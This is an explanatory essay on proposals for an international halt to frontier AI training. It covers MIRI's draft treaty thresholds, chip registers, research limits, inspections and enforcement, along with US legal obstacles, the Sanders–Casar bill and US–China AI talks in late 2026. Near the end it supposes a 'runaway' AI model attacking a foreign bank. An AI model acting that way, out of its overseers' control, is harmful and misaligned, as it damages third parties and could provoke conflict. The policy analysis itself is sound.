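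The institute also released a US poll, which Hardin (2026) describes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64% of respondents wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety, and 5% supported current, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because people can object to a lack of regulation without objecting to building superintelligence, and some respondents may have had no opinion.

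### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, proposed a worldwide moratorium based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's version is useful because it gives numbers and explains each article, although Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses that would need more study.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council. They would at first be the council's only members, and each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work and, in an emergency, could immediately change a threshold for up to 30 days.

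| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit. The EU's extra duties for the most capable models begin at 10^25 and California's law at 10^26, so the treaty would forbid some models too small to trigger either. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better training methods will produce more capable models with the same computation.

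People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. The lower cap on further training is meant to stop developers from making large improvements to these models.

The treaty works like a licensing system for training runs between its two main thresholds. A developer would hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate the computation the run needed. US and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above 10^24, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

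### Tracking chips and limiting research

Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the thresholds. The draft would require each country, within 120 days, to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. Each country would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips, though some with small clusters would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

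Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The number also fits the training limits. Under favourable assumptions, such a cluster performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. It reaches 10^22 in a week, but for a banned run it would need:

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16 per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would finish in under three hours. Occasional visits would therefore be useless at large sites, and the draft requires continuous monitoring there. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun the jobs an operator had declared. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would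 have to switch the chips off.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and production would stop at any factory they couldn't monitor. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty.

The most unusual part of the draft limits research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would class each activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

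To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that probably hundreds are critical to frontier development. Monitoring a group of that size is conceivable, but it would place a heavy burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

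### Inspections, breaches and the end of the ban

A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers and their families would receive protection and, if necessary, asylum.

The procedure has a serious flaw because the council must agree unanimously to a challenge inspection, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. Both would still have their own intelligence services, which the draft relies on heavily.

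A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then order more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop a superintelligence project, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. This threat might deter a small country, but an airstrike on the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. The treaty would therefore hold between those two only while both feared superintelligence more than falling behind.

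The ban would have no end date and could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement on the methods, and strong controls on misuse. Any new development might then go through a single, globally monitored project. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

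### Why aim at computation?

Governments would prefer to ban dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also point out that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. They would set a limit on computation that triggers a pause, and use broad ability tests to adjust that limit. For example, if a new model matched an older one's abilities with half the computation, regulators would have a reason to lower the limit.

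Computation also depends on hardware that few companies can make. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a Brookings response to the 2023 letter, argues by contrast that computing power is readily available and has endless legitimate uses, unlike uranium or centrifuges. That is true of a few chips, but a frontier model requires thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide.

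### How governments could lose the option

A compute threshold becomes weaker as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A hundredfold improvement would reduce the computation for a model that now takes 10^24 operations to 10^22, which an unmonitored cluster could perform in a week. This improvement would take about four years at the slower rate (3^4.2 ≈ 100) and just over one year at the faster. A treaty that capped computation but did not restrict research might therefore fail before its second review conference, since the draft treaty schedules one every three years.

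Developers could also evade the threshold through distributed training, in which many small clusters work on one model. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled group might disguise its traffic.

Chips are also spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. A ban could fail even if governments tracked the great majority of chips, because its success depends on the absolute number that remain hidden. Countries that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips, and may refuse to let rivals into military data centres.

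Creating a dangerous model is the hardest change to reverse. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and a developer saves many copies during training. The developer could not prove to another country that it had deleted them all. Once the model exists, governments would have to control who runs it, which is far harder than controlling training. Barnett applies this argument to any model that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one.

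MIRI's plan lets people keep using existing models because it assumes that none is dangerous enough to restrict. By late 2026 this was doubtful. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and METR thought AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now might also have to restrict existing models, in which case inspectors would need to know what people were using them for.

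Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and keep chipmaking machines in a few countries. These steps would not stop any training, and they would cost much less than a halt. A government that only wanted to cap computation or slow development would also need them.

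### Countries outside the ban

Brookings observes that a US moratorium has no force abroad. Scher and colleagues agree that acting alone would achieve little. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the United States in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They propose making membership valuable by letting members buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while denying outsiders both the chips and the machines to make them. Belfield suggests using the same incentive to support licensing. An international agency would certify each country's rules on frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips.

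Enforcing a halt by controlling AI chips could work well while so few companies make them, but China is building its own supply chain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which MIRI takes as a model, has 191 members, yet it did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building weapons. Four failures in half a century may be a good record for nuclear weapons, but MIRI's researchers think a single failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.

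### Stored-up hardware

Factories can keep making chips while training is banned. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year during a four-year halt, developers would restart with 16 times as much. This compute overhang could let them train models far more capable than their previous ones, with little chance to study models of intermediate capability.

The draft has a partial remedy. The council may limit yearly chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth, and the research limits would slow the development of better designs and methods. But the production cap is optional, and the two governments might not want to use it if demand for existing AI services kept growing.

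Destroying the chips would be more effective. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what a superintelligence project requires, but everyone would lose the services those chips provide. A less drastic option is to end the ban gradually by raising the threshold in small steps. That would limit the jump, provided inspectors stayed after the ban began to lift.

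### Delayed benefits

Brookings expects a moratorium to delay progress in drug development, diagnosis, climate modelling and education, as well as benefits nobody can foresee. MIRI's draft avoids some of this delay by leaving existing models in use and exempting specialised ones. For example, a hospital could keep its diagnostic software, and researchers could improve it.

The exemption doesn't help where the benefit would come from a better general-purpose model, because the treaty is meant to prevent such models. Existing models would also become outdated, since developers could do only limited further training on them. Some patients would die waiting for drugs delayed by the halt, and this harm would grow every year. Whether the halt would be justified despite these deaths depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

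### Power and permanence

A system that tracks chips, approves training runs and interviews scientists could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If AI would otherwise become an ordinary technology that many companies sell, the treaty would concentrate power more than having no treaty.

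The two leading countries could also amend the treaty by agreeing with each other, while other members could only make recommendations.

A temporary ban could become permanent because lifting it would take the agreement of both governments, and either might refuse if the other stood to gain more. Officials could always find another problem to solve first, since the possible conditions for lifting the ban include addressing unemployment and geopolitical instability. The review conferences every three years would require a discussion but not a decision. Scher and colleagues would rather risk a halt that is too long, because leaders could shorten it if the problem proved easier than expected.

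Brookings predicts that as a six-month moratorium neared its end, people would disagree about whether to extend, lift or replace it, and companies would be unable to plan.

### Constitutional and enforcement problems in the United States

Brookings considered the 2023 proposal and found no federal or state body with clear authority to stop the training of large models. Congress could pass a law under its power over commerce, but companies would challenge it immediately. They would have a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment protects using lawfully obtained data to train a model.

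*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill Sanders and Casar announced on 23 September 2026, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has established rules and a review process. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

The bill's broad definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By late 2026 this might cover models already on sale. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but there is not yet a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

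The First Amendment threatens limits on research more than limits on computation. A cap on chips restricts what a company does with machines, whereas MIRI's draft also restricts what people may teach and publish. The United States has restricted information about nuclear weapons since 1946, even when private citizens produce it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Separately, the government would have to compensate owners if it seized their chips.

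Brookings expected enforcement to rely on companies' own declarations because the government lacked the staff and equipment to check them. A chip registry and inspectors would address much of that objection, but the United States would have to create both before a moratorium could use them.

### What inspectors can and cannot verify

| Question | What inspectors could do now | What they could not do reliably |
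|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Find the largest data centres from their size, heat and power use; trace sales records | Find clusters of fewer than about 100 chips |
| What are the chips doing? | Watch them on site, measure power and network traffic, rerun declared jobs | Monitor them remotely if the owner is willing to tamper |
| Has a developer deleted a model? | Watch the developer for signs of copying | Prove that no copy remains |
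| Has banned research stopped? | Interview researchers and listen to whistleblowers | Detect a few people working on ordinary computers |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but are unsure whether they could find those with 1,000. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in monitoring strong enough to resist covert tampering by a government. Until then, inspectors would have to work inside the data centres or confirm that the chips were off.

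The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks despite deep mistrust, letting each other's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Inspectors can count missiles, whereas AI models are harder to track because they can be copied onto a disk. AI verification therefore looks good enough to detect a very large training run in a declared data centre, but not yet to rule out a small secret project or a hidden copy of an existing model.

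### Where governments stood in late 2026

The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

Talks between the United States and China had moved further, though towards a much smaller goal. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials thought Washington would also learn from these talks how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. By September the two countries had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents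 that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public at the time.

Later that month the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both countries committed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

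An incident channel could still be valuable. If a runaway American model attacked a Chinese bank, a quick explanation might keep officials from mistaking the attack for an act of war. Scher and colleagues include such secure channels in the second of six stages, which begin before their treaty and continue after it. In the same stage, the two governments would also tell each other about their data centres and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would test ways of checking how chips are used. By early December, neither government appeared to have publicly offered to do any of this or to limit training.
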